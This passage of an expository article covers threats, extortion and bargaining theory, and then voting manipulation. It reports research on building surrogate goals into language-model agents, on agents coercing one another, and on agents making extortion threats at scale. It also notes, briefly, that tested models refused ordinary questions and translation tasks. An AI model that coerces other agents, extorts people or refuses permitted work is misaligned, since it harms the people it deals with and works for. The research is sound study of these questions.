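The racketeer meets all the conditions if the default is quiet. His tenant loses $10 by paying and $30 worth of quiet by refusing, and the noise annoys the racketeer too. In the music lover's building the default is noise, so paying makes the tenant better off and refusing changes nothing. Fairness isn't one of the conditions, so people can extort something they deserve. A boycott by customers who want equal treatment might count as extortion.

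The difficulty is agreeing on the default. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet government thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each government could therefore use the same diagram to accuse the other of extortion.

The third condition also excludes threats that the proposer would be glad to carry out, and these can be the easiest to believe. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier 2002) models a threatener who can carry out his threat only once and can't bind himself in advance. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he can't extract money from the victim. If he would benefit, as a photographer would from selling embarrassing pictures to a newspaper, he may succeed, depending on whether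 he could repeat the threat after the victim has paid.

The policy test is meant to work without an agreed default. It considers how the target would do if he had a reputation for refusing proposals of this kind. If he would do better, the proposal is a threat, and if he would do worse, it is an offer. Suppose both tenants were known for never paying. The racketeer would have no reason to play, so his tenant would get quiet for free. The music lover would keep playing, and his tenant would miss a deal worth $20 to him. The test therefore classifies the racketeer's proposal as a threat and the music lover's as an offer, which is the usual judgment, and the result is the same even after the racketeer has played every night for a month.

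The policy test fails on Nozick's example of the slave. The slave's owner has been beating him for no reason, and proposes to stop if the slave does what he asks. The owner would continue the beatings if the slave had a reputation for refusing, so the slave could only lose by having one. The test therefore classifies the proposal as an offer, just as the predictive baseline did.

Ordinary haggling causes a different problem for the test. Suppose the music lover would accept $5 but asks for $25. His tenant would benefit from a reputation for refusing high prices, but not from one for refusing all prices. Whether the music lover is making a threat therefore depends on what counts as a proposal "of this kind", and the test doesn't define that phrase.

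The policy test also counts some self-defence as a threat. Suppose a woman would scream and kick if anyone grabbed her handbag. A thief would do better with a reputation for ignoring screams and kicks, so by this test she is threatening him. In a sense she is, and so is a state that prosecutes thieves. *Factors of extortion scenarios* puts criminal prosecution among "legitimate" threats and notes how blurred the line is. But to explain why she isn't an extortionist, we have to say that the handbag is hers, and the test ignores ownership. It is therefore better at showing when refusing would discourage a proposal than at showing who is in the wrong.

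Even the first of these tasks requires knowing what someone would have done in other circumstances. A neighbour might like loud music a little, and have bought larger speakers after his first tenant paid him to turn it down. He himself may not know how loudly he would play it if nobody paid him.

### Boundaries as a baseline

Critch suggests looking for the baseline in the boundaries that separate people. His argument begins with the fact that Nash's original solution requires a fixed disagreement point, which utility theory doesn't supply. Negotiators usually take each side's best alternative to an agreement as that point.

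Critch points out that this alternative isn't fixed in practice. A businesswoman might go home and forget about talks that fail in the ordinary way, but have the other side arrested if they made an unacceptable threat. Each party can affect what the other gets after a breakdown, and can decide how after seeing how the negotiation goes. A fixed disagreement point therefore makes sense only if something protects it. For many people, the disagreement point is going home after an argument and getting on with their lives. Norms against attacking people and in favour of minding one's own business protect this option, which makes bargaining simpler.

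By a boundary Critch means a layer that separates a living system from its environment and whose location isn't purely a matter of the system's own opinion. His examples include a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. He proposes three questions for finding the disagreement point:

- Is there already a physical boundary between the parties, and is it strong enough to withdraw behind?
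- If not, does a social convention protect one?
- If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which positions they would occupy?

He describes this as a research idea and gives no axioms or formula. He thinks it could help game theorists describe wars, which usually involve breaching existing boundaries and settling new ones.

In a comment on Critch's post, Jan Kulveit objected that other fields already had the idea. He cited work on living systems by Karl Friston and others, research on how organisms produce and maintain themselves, and papers inspired by biology. He agreed that the idea was less common in economics and game theory. Critch accepted the references and replied that his claim concerned only fields built on utility theory, which had not adequately absorbed this work. The exchange bears on how original the proposal is, but not on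 whether it works.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that parties who cannot agree within one set of boundaries might escalate the conflict and bargain again within tighter, less comfortable ones. In his account, bargaining would have a series of disagreement points instead of one.

Boundaries handle some cases better than the earlier tests. A beating crosses the boundary of a slave's skin even if his owner beats him routinely. The shopkeeper's window and Bob's savings are also easy cases, but the neighbours are harder. Sound passes through the tenant's wall in both buildings, so if noise crosses a boundary, both men are at fault. But Critch mentions a norm that people may do as they like in the privacy of their own homes, and by that norm neither man is at fault. We must decide which home to protect and how much noise counts as an intrusion, since nobody thinks a cough through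 the wall does.

So boundaries seem to move the normative choice more than remove it. Critch's second question is about a convention, and his third is about what people would agree to under fair conditions. Even a physical fence may be where it is because of an earlier threat. But people who disagree about what each of them deserves can often still see a fence and agree on where it is, so the choice may be easier to make in terms of boundaries.

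### Threatening to reward someone

An extortioner can threaten to give money away, though we usually think of extortion as involving punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) begins with a two-player base game that has a single equilibrium, in which neither player chooses at random. An outsider then makes one player a binding proposal: pay me a fee, c₁, or I will pay the other player c₂ whenever that player takes a certain action.

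If the first player pays the fee, the two play the accept game, which is the base game with c₁ subtracted from the first player's payoff in every outcome. Because the subtraction is the same in every outcome, it doesn't change the equilibrium. If the first player refuses, the two play the decline game, in which the second player receives an extra c₂ for taking the rewarded action.

The worked example in the paper uses abstract actions, but it fits a bakery and a café that each decide whether to advertise their street:

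| Payoffs (bakery, café) | Café doesn't advertise | Café advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery doesn't advertise | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bakery advertises | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

The baker and the café owner each earn 2 more by advertising, whatever the other does, so both advertise and earn 10. An outsider now demands 2 from the baker and says he will otherwise give the café owner 3 for not advertising. If the baker refuses, the café owner earns 11 by not advertising and only 10 by advertising, so she stops. The baker still does best by advertising, but he earns only 6. Paying the outsider would leave him with 8, so he pays. The outsider collects 2 and never has to give the café owner anything.

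The scheme has three requirements. First, the reward must be large enough that the rewarded action is the second player's best choice, given the first player's best reply to it. Second, it must draw the second player away from the original equilibrium, so that only the new one remains. In the example, both require a reward above 2, which is what the café owner gives up by not advertising. Third, the victim must do better by paying the fee c₁ than by refusing, so u(s\*) − c₁ > u(s′), where u(s\*) is the victim's payoff in the original equilibrium and u(s′) the payoff in the new one. The baker would therefore pay any fee below 4.

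Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25% of all games with two players and two actions each are vulnerable to this scheme. They are the games with a single equilibrium of this kind in which at least one player gets their best possible outcome. Games in which both players get their best outcome, like this one, are the most vulnerable, because the outsider can pick either player as the victim. If the reward has to go to the victim, the share falls to one in six.

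The proposal is a threat by several of the tests. The baker would normally earn 10 and would get 6 by refusing. The proposal also meets the conditions of the game tree, and a baker with a reputation for refusing would be safe, since the outsider would lose 3 and gain nothing. But the outsider has a right to give away his money, and the café owner has no duty to advertise, so under the moral baseline the baker has no complaint unless we add a rule about the purpose of gifts. The boundary test doesn't count the proposal as a threat either, because nobody has entered the baker's bakery or touched his property, and his loss comes from the free choice of a café owner who would be delighted if he refused.

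*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the same payoffs support opposite judgements. A supplier of a harmful product and its buyers each earn 10 at a high level of production. Someone then offers the supplier a choice between paying 3 and receiving 2 for producing less. If it doesn't pay, it cuts production to collect the reward, its buyers cut back as well, and it ends up with 6. If it pays, it ends up with 7. The paper suggests that the proposer could be a government offering a choice between a tax and a subsidy, or a dominant firm extorting a smaller one. Anyone who condemns only the firm must be relying on the government's right to tax, which the payoffs don't include.

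Like Alice's threat to press her button, these schemes need binding commitments. Ramírez and colleagues think these could come from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Software agents could use them to make such threats at scale. The analysis also assumes self-interested players who all know that the others are rational. The 2023 paper tested simulated agents that learn by repeating whatever has worked well. In some games, they did not always settle on the predicted outcome, and when they didn't, the outsider would have done better to make no proposal.

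### Why the law punishes some threats

Blackmail is a hard case for the moral baseline. It is generally legal to reveal true information that damages someone's reputation, but generally a crime to threaten to reveal it unless they pay (Levy 2007, *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*). Most scholars find this paradoxical, because the law allows a person to threaten disclosure and to ask for money separately. If the victim has no right to silence, the blackmailer isn't proposing to leave him worse off than he ought to be. According to Kiener, some theorists respond that a proposal can also be illegitimate because it ties a permissible act to an improper demand.

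In *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (1993), the legal economist Steven Shavell instead looks at what the law achieves. He considers blackmail along with extortion, which he defines as threatening future injury to a person or their property, and robbery, which involves threatening immediate physical harm. He argues that blackmailers, like robbers, put people in a compromising position and then threaten to make it worse unless they pay. Punishing blackmail lets people express themselves and act freely without fearing they will have to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts secret.

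This approach is also compatible with the law allowing some threats. Shavell gives the example of a customer who threatens to shop elsewhere unless the price comes down. A shop might well do better with a reputation for never giving in to such customers, so the policy test could class her with the racketeer. But banning such threats would protect shops from competition and leave most buyers worse off. The same reasoning distinguishes the two neighbours. A law against the racketeer's business would give his tenant quiet and remove the incentive to make noise for money, whereas a law against the music lover's offer would leave his tenant with the noise.

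Suppose a photographer demands money to withhold pictures that he would otherwise sell to a newspaper. The man in the pictures may be glad of the chance to pay, and a reputation for refusing would only get them published, so by the policy test the photographer is making an offer. Shavell's argument still counts in favour of punishing him, because if photographers could charge for silence, other people would have to worry about paying to keep lawful behaviour secret. The ban protects those people, but the man in the pictures loses the chance to buy silence.

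## Bargaining rules and agents that resist threats

Alice can make her threat believable by betting a friend that she will press the button. Bob can protect himself in the same way, by betting someone $10,000 that he will never pay to stop a threat to his money. Giving in would then cost him the bet plus whatever he paid Alice, which is more than the $10,000 she can destroy. If she hears about his bet before she commits herself, she has no reason to threaten him.

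A victim who refuses to give in can still get hurt, so theorists have also looked for bargaining rules that don't reward threats and for ways to make threats harmless even if carried out.

### Refusing every threat

Bob's commitment deters Alice only if she is almost certain that he will refuse. If she binds herself to press the button unless he pays $4,750, she gains $4,750 when he pays and loses $500 when he refuses. The threat is worth making unless she thinks the chance of refusal is above about 90.5%, so even someone known to refuse nine times out of ten would be worth threatening.

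If Alice misjudges Bob and carries out her threat, he loses everything. Committing to refuse makes more sense if he expects many people to threaten him, since refusing once, even at a loss, may discourage the rest.

The worst case is when both sides have committed to not giving in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. One driver proposes tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and adds that he will crash rather than be the one who always gives way. The other calls this a threat, says she never gives in to threats, and drives straight on. He has the same policy, so they crash. Each needed a way to tell a threat from a fair demand, but the tests for that often give conflicting results.

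The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a milder policy for people with different ideas of fairness. Suppose two people will get $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. One thinks an equal split is fair, and the other demands $60. The first person accepts with a probability just under 5/6. They still reach a deal most of the time, but the second person can expect slightly less than $50 and so gains nothing by asking for more than half.

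This policy helps Bob much less. Alice's threat is so cheap to carry out that he could give in to a demand for $4,750 at most 9.5% of the time without leaving her an expected gain. For a demand of $1,000, the limit is a third of the time.

### A fallback that both sides mean

The coco value also gives Alice $4,750 of Bob's money, and its settlement depends on what each side could do to the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, points out that this rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other, even if nobody uses them.

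Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that an extra action never lowers a player's value, and uses the game of Chicken as a counterexample. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If the driver is given a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that he swerve sometimes.

The post suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point instead. This is a plan for what both players will do without a deal, perhaps using a shared coin toss, and neither would want to depart from it. Alice would not press the button without a deal, so the disagreement point is $10,000 each and Bob pays nothing. The two hot-dog sellers would both go to the beach without a deal, so their settlement stays the same.

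Many games have several correlated equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one. A commenter also objected that players would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. Suppose Alice learns to enjoy destroying Bob's money. If the enjoyment is worth $499 to her, it doesn't cover the cost of pressing the button, and Bob still owes her nothing. If it is worth $501, she would press the button without a deal, and Bob has to pay her about $5,000.

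### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, removes this jump. It is simplest when one player can act and the other can only pay, as with Alice and Bob. The player who can act gets as much as they could have got by choosing the action they like best, with no payments. The other player gets the rest of the largest total the two can achieve.

Alice does best for herself by leaving the button alone, which gives her $10,000. The largest total is $20,000, so Bob also gets $10,000 and pays her nothing. If she enjoyed pressing the button as much as having another $501, she could get the equivalent of $10,001 by pressing it, and Bob would pay her $1. (In practice he would add a cent so that she prefers the deal.)

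In this simple case, Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- Each player gets at least what they could guarantee for themselves.
- The players never settle on one outcome if another would be better for both.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
- Gaining an action never lowers the value of the player who can act.
- Adding free buttons that destroy either player's payoff, whatever their strength, changes nothing.

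To apply the proof to Alice, first suppose she has no button and can only leave Bob's money alone. Each of them is sure of $10,000 and the total is only $20,000, so each gets $10,000. Now we give her free buttons that destroy any amount of her money or his. By the last condition, this changes nothing. Adding her real button, which destroys $500 of hers and $10,000 of his, also changes nothing, because one of the free buttons already does that. Then we take the free buttons away. Losing them can't raise Alice's value above $10,000, and she can still guarantee that much by pressing nothing, so she and Bob each get exactly $10,000.

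When both players can act, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value uses what Diffractor calls an initiative game. The player with the initiative commits to an action, expecting the other to respond selfishly, and pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff instead. The other player can then suggest a better plan for the two of them and keep any further gain, as long as the player with the initiative does no worse. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get with and without the initiative.

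The hot-dog sellers, for example, together earn the most, $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. If the first seller has the initiative, he commits to the beach. The second could earn $100 by joining him there, so he makes sure she gets $100 for going to the airport. He keeps the other $580.

If the second seller has the initiative, she commits to the beach. The first seller would earn $300 by joining her but only $240 at the airport, so she pays him $60 to go to the airport, which leaves her $140. He then suggests swapping places, guaranteeing her the same $140 and keeping the other $540. Averaging the two cases gives $560 for him and $120 for her.

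ROSE values can also be calculated with a formula. Let T be the largest total the players can achieve. For each action the first player could commit to, take the largest total still possible and subtract the most the second player could get by responding selfishly. The largest of these differences, s₁, is the amount the first player could extract by moving first. Define s₂ in the same way for the second player. The first player's ROSE value is (T + s₁ − s₂)/2. Nash's formula for bargaining with money is the same, except that it uses the players' disagreement payoffs instead of s₁ and s₂.

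The formula shows why a player gains nothing by destroying another player's payoff. Suppose Alice commits to destroying $10,000 of Bob's money whatever he does. The largest possible total and the most Bob could get by responding selfishly both fall by $10,000, so the difference between them stays the same. Diffractor proves that, for any number of players, giving everyone free buttons that destroy any amount of anyone's payoff doesn't change any of the ROSE values.

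The three rules lead to very different payments:

| Payment | Coco value | Correlated equilibrium as fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob to Alice | $4,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Bob to Alice, if she enjoys pressing the button ($501) | $5,000.50 | $5,000.50 | $1 |
| Tenant to racketeer | $14.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Tenant to music lover | $17 | $17 | $4 |
| First hot-dog seller to second | $160 | $160 | $40 |

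Both alternatives to the coco value treat the racketeer and the music lover differently, because they depend on what each man would do if nobody paid him. The ROSE value also gives the music lover only what the music is worth to him, so nearly all the benefit of the deal goes to his tenant.

### Doubts about the ROSE value

Diffractor called the rule threat-resistant rather than threat-proof because the result covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Real threats are usually conditional. Suppose Alice can wire her button to go off unless Bob hands over $9,999. As with Schelling's firm offers, whoever commits first wins. Alice ends up with $19,999 if she commits first, and both keep their $10,000 if Bob does. On average she gets about $15,000, slightly more than the coco value gives her.

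The ROSE value still has one advantage here, because Alice can't earn more by making the threat worse. If the button would also put Bob $100,000 in debt, his payment under the coco value would rise to $54,750. Under the ROSE value, a demand for $9,999 would still earn her only about $5,000. Diffractor writes that conditional threats pay in proportion to "what you're getting out of them". If both players became expert at making them, the result would be much like a coin toss over who gets their way.

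The rule can also seem unfair to honest sellers. One reader imagined a baker who has made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value the customer gets it for a cent. The reply is that the baker should phone her to agree on a price before he starts baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she will have to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does.

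This covers the baker's costs, but he makes only a cent of profit however much she values the bread. He does better if he can refuse to sell below a stated price. When both buyer and seller can hold out like this, the ROSE value puts the price halfway between their limits. For example, someone who values an object at $5 would sell it for $9 to someone who values it at $13. But "no bread unless you pay" is a conditional commitment, just like the wired button. A model that lets the baker bargain for a profit therefore also gives Alice a way to extort money.

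When the players can't pay each other, some games have several ROSE solutions, and the players may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggested that they bargain over the choice, then over any disagreement that remains, and so on. Each round should leave less to disagree about, but Diffractor had not proved that it would. Diffractor later reported finding another rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that the rule still needed a lot of work.

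Diffractor also had not derived the ROSE value from simpler assumptions about how agents behave. An arbitrator could apply it, or two players could agree to follow it. But if Alice ignores it and has already committed to pressing the button unless Bob pays, he still has to choose between paying her and losing his money.

### Surrogate goals

Suppose Bob has an AI agent negotiate for him. He gives it the extra goal of stopping Alice from burning $500 of her own money, and makes it care about this exactly as much as about his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to burn the $500 instead of threatening to press the button. The agent is just as likely to give in, and the threat costs her just as much to carry out. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

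Tobias Baumann described this idea, called a surrogate goal, in 2017. It doesn't stop Alice from making threats or reduce what she can expect to earn from them, so Bob may still lose $4,750. But it protects him from the $10,000 loss if bargaining fails.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out two advantages of surrogate goals over a commitment to refuse. A surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side, which therefore has less reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is or whether she would have threatened him at all, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him in peace.

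The scheme works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about her money being burned. Even then, if the agent cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice didn't understand surrogate goals and made that threat anyway, his agent would respond differently to a real danger than it would have before the change.

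### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer named in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that, however the players play, everyone does at least as well as if they had played the original game the same way. An ordinary Pareto improvement is better than some particular outcome, but players can accept a safe one without agreeing on what would otherwise have happened.

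Chicken shows why this is useful. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a coin toss, since each thinks they would do better without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer them a different agreement. In their version of the game, the second driver has a third option, to concede, which gives her 0 and the first driver 8. She would never choose it, because swerving always gives her more. But 8 is a larger total than any other outcome offers, and the agreement makes use of it:

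| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the first swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers first commit to a rule that turns each pair of written choices into real actions and payments. Each then writes "straight" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together. If only the second driver writes "swerve", she concedes and the first driver gives her 3 of his 8. If both write "straight", they use a lottery between crashing and swerving that gives each an average of −2.

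Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5. Because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, the drivers face the same strategic problem as before and should play the same way. Whatever they write, neither does worse than in the original game, and at least one does better.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to players who act through computer programs. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result would be wasteful, such as when neither would back down, they switch to an outcome at least as good for both players.

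Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Agreements like the one above, with slips and payments, were possible much more often than earlier kinds and brought larger gains. But a game may have many safe Pareto improvements, and players who prefer different ones have to bargain over which to adopt. Payments tended to make this bargaining harder because they let the players argue over how to share the gains. Agreements that change the goals of the players' representatives tended to leave less to argue about.

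### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Surrogate goals are practical only if developers can give them to AI agents without changing anything else. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents could sometimes coerce one another, though coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than deception or persuasion.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the matching surrogate threat, it says it will burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking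 pineapple pizzas.

The model had to decide whether to give in. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one. They had to adjust the instructions for the original models to get a useful comparison, because some had hardly ever given in to threats and others had given in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

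They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know at the last step that the original threat was harmless.
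- **Three steps with trained translation:** the same procedure, with fine-tuning for the second step.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original responses most closely. The three-step approach was almost as close, and simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning worked better when the training examples came from the model itself than when they came from the more capable GPT-4.

The three-step approach had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these scenarios and not, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and simple prompting by a little over 5%, or more than 10% if the model had to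 answer without reasoning first. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of them, apparently because it refused more questions.

The evidence for fine-tuning comes only from GPT-3.5, an old model that the researchers fine-tuned in April 2024. It often refused to translate threats, so they got three-step results from it for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The other models they name, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Newer models may follow the three steps more reliably, but they may also respond to threats differently in the first place.

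The scenarios were simple too, since the model could only give in or refuse. A real business owner might answer a smear campaign with his own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The threats were also fixed text, with no opponent who could choose between them. The experiments therefore show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, but they don't test whether a threatener would agree to make the harmless one.

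## Misreporting preferences in voting and in AI training

Three friends are choosing one of four films, A, B, C and D. They use the Borda count, a voting rule that the French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda defended in the eighteenth century. Each friend ranks the films, and a film gets 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Maya ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7.

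If Maya instead pretends that B, her second choice, is the worst of the four and reports A, C, D, B, then B loses two points and A wins by 7 to 6.

Her friends could do the same to her favourite. If they both report B, C, D, A while Maya reports A, C, D, B, then B and C tie with 6 points each, and the group may watch C, which all three actually rank third.

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe other harms of misreporting. A popular candidate can lose because everyone expects her to lose and votes for somebody else, and nobody learns how popular she was. Well-informed voters gain an advantage over the rest, and people waste effort working out how to vote.

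### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Almost every voting rule has this weakness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter, allow any ranking, and pick a single winner without using chance. At least one of the following is true of every such rule:

- One particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
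- No more than two options can ever win.
- In some situation, a voter can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking.

A proof for two voters and three options shows where the trouble comes from. It follows lecture notes by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah. Kim and Lee are choosing between curry, pizza and noodles, using a strategyproof rule under which any of the three can win. Such a rule never picks an option if both voters prefer the same alternative to it. (This takes a short proof of its own.)

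Suppose Kim ranks curry first and pizza second, while Lee ranks pizza first and curry second. Noodles can't win, so suppose curry does. If Lee moved curry to the bottom of his ranking, noodles still couldn't win, because both would rank pizza above them. Pizza couldn't win either, because then Lee would have had a reason to lie. So curry wins again.

Someone in Lee's place who really does rank curry last is getting his worst option, so he would gain from any other report that changed the outcome. Under a strategyproof rule, curry must therefore win whatever Lee reports. It must also win whenever Kim ranks it first, however she ranks the rest, since otherwise she would do better to report her original ranking. Kim can therefore impose curry by ranking it first.

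Next, suppose Kim ranks pizza first and noodles second, while Lee ranks them the other way round. By the same reasoning, either Kim can impose pizza or Lee can impose noodles. But Lee can't impose noodles, because Kim could put curry first at the same time and they can't both get their way. So Kim can impose pizza. Swapping the two dishes in this argument shows that she can also impose noodles, so she is a dictator. If pizza had won at the start, Lee would have been the dictator instead.

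The argument works only if there is a third option. If the only choices are curry and pizza, the two can use a rule such as "curry unless we both want pizza", and neither can gain by misreporting.

Changing the form of the ballot doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about games, which also covers procedures where voters give grades or vote in several rounds. Unless such a procedure has a dictator or only two possible outcomes, a voter's best action sometimes depends on what the others do. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and a voter may need to know a lot about the other ballots to exploit it.

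### Ways around the theorem

One way to discourage misreporting is to use a rule only where people's preferences have a suitable shape. For example, five colleagues might want their office thermostat at 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, with each liking a temperature less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked.

If the office adopts the median, 20 degrees, nobody can gain by lying. The colleague who wants 23 would change nothing by asking for 30, and asking for less than 20 would only make the office colder. If the office used the average, she could ask for 39 degrees and get exactly 23.

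This works only if preferences are single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked would force some voters to lie. Voting on several issues at once adds another condition. The colleagues can take separate medians for the temperature and the lighting, but this is safe from misreporting only if nobody's preferred temperature depends on how bright the room is.

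Another way to discourage misreporting is to charge people for their influence on the outcome. The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Suppose three housemates have a fund that will buy either a television or a sofa. To Priya, the television is worth £50 more than the sofa. The sofa is worth £30 more than the television to Quinn, and £10 more to Rosa. Each housemate reports how much more their preferred item is worth to them, and they buy the item with the larger total. Each then pays the amount that the others lose because of that person's report.

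The television wins by £50 to £40. Without Priya, the other two would have got the sofa, so she pays £40. Quinn and Rosa pay nothing, because the television would have won without either of them. Priya can't lower her payment by claiming less, and if she claims less than £40 she loses the television. Quinn could win the sofa by claiming £45, but he would pay £40 for something worth £30 to him.

The scheme assumes that people can afford to pay and that money is a fair measure of what they want. Priya's £40 also has to leave the house, because if Quinn and Rosa received it, they would have a reason to exaggerate. The scheme protects only against people who lie alone. If Quinn and Rosa both claim £60, the sofa wins by £120 to £50. Either claim alone would have been enough to win, so neither of them pays anything.

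Only a limited class of lotteries gives voters no reason to lie. The three friends could draw one ballot from a hat and watch that person's favourite film, or draw two films and take a majority vote between them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, called a lottery strategyproof if lying never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their true ranking. He proved that when voters rank the options without ties, every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of procedures in which only one voter's ballot counts and procedures in which only two fixed options can win.

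These lotteries can miss an obvious compromise. Suppose Kim values curry at 10, noodles at 9 and pizza at 0, while Lee values pizza at 10, noodles at 9 and curry at 0. Drawing one ballot at random gives each of them an expected utility of 5, though both would prefer noodles for certain. Gibbard called all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to make decisions.

Computer scientists have also looked for voting rules under which a useful lie exists but is hard to find. Under the Borda count, a voter acting alone can easily find a useful lie when one exists, using a method from 1989 that Conitzer and Walsh describe. She puts her favourite first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating the favourite. Maya can't put B second, since that would bring B's total to 8 points, but she can put C second and D third, which leaves B last.

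Finding a successful lie is harder for two voters coordinating under the Borda count, or for a single voter under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places in each round. Both problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But the hardest cases may be rare. Conitzer and Walsh report that one program could often quickly find a successful lie under instant-runoff voting, even with hundreds of options. With only four options, a voter can try all 24 rankings.

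### Bribed and threatened voters

Suppose the owner of the office building pays for the heating and wants to save money. He needs to sway only one person, because if the colleague who wants 20 degrees reports 17, the median falls to 18. The median rule is strategyproof, but it doesn't prevent this kind of outside influence.

He could pay her for reporting 17. Strategyproofness guarantees that lying can't get her a temperature she likes better, but the model contains only temperatures, and she is lying for the money. Or he could threaten to end the company's lease if the result is above 18. She then sincerely prefers 18 degrees with an office to 20 without one, so the theory counts her vote for 18 as truthful. It also counts a smoker's vote against a tobacco tax as truthful when he opposes the tax because of a craving he wishes he didn't have.

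People who design elections deal with bribes and threats by controlling who can see the ballots. When voters declared their choices in public, a landlord could check how his tenants had voted. Victoria and South Australia introduced secret ballots in 1856, and Britain followed in 1872. If the building's owner can't see the ballots, the employee can take his money, vote for 20 and tell him she voted for 17, so he has little reason to bribe or threaten her.

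Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to prove how they had voted, a vote buyer would pay only for proof, and a bully would punish anyone who didn't provide it. Voters are better off without that option, which violates the condition in Kalai and Kalai's bargaining theory that an extra action never lowers a player's value.

Cryptographers call a voting system receipt-free if voters can't get proof of how they voted, even if they want to sell their votes. This requirement makes it harder to let voters check the count, since a buyer could also use a record of the vote. Some electronic systems let a voter confirm that the count includes her encrypted ballot without letting her show anyone else what it contains.

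A stricter standard, coercion resistance, also requires protecting voters from a bully who orders them not to vote or demands their login details. In one approach, voters can give the bully fake login details that seem to work, but the system secretly ignores any vote cast with them.

Ranked ballots can let a vote buyer check whether a voter followed his instructions, even if officials publish the ballots without names. With ten candidates, the buyer can tell the voter to rank the buyer's candidate first and the other nine in a particular order. There are 362,880 possible orders, so probably no other voter will use the one he chooses, and he can look for it among the published ballots.

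A secret ballot also doesn't help against the threat to end the lease, because the threat depends on the result, which everyone can see. It doesn't stop someone from paying people to stay at home, or from watching a relative fill in a postal ballot, either.

### AI training as an election

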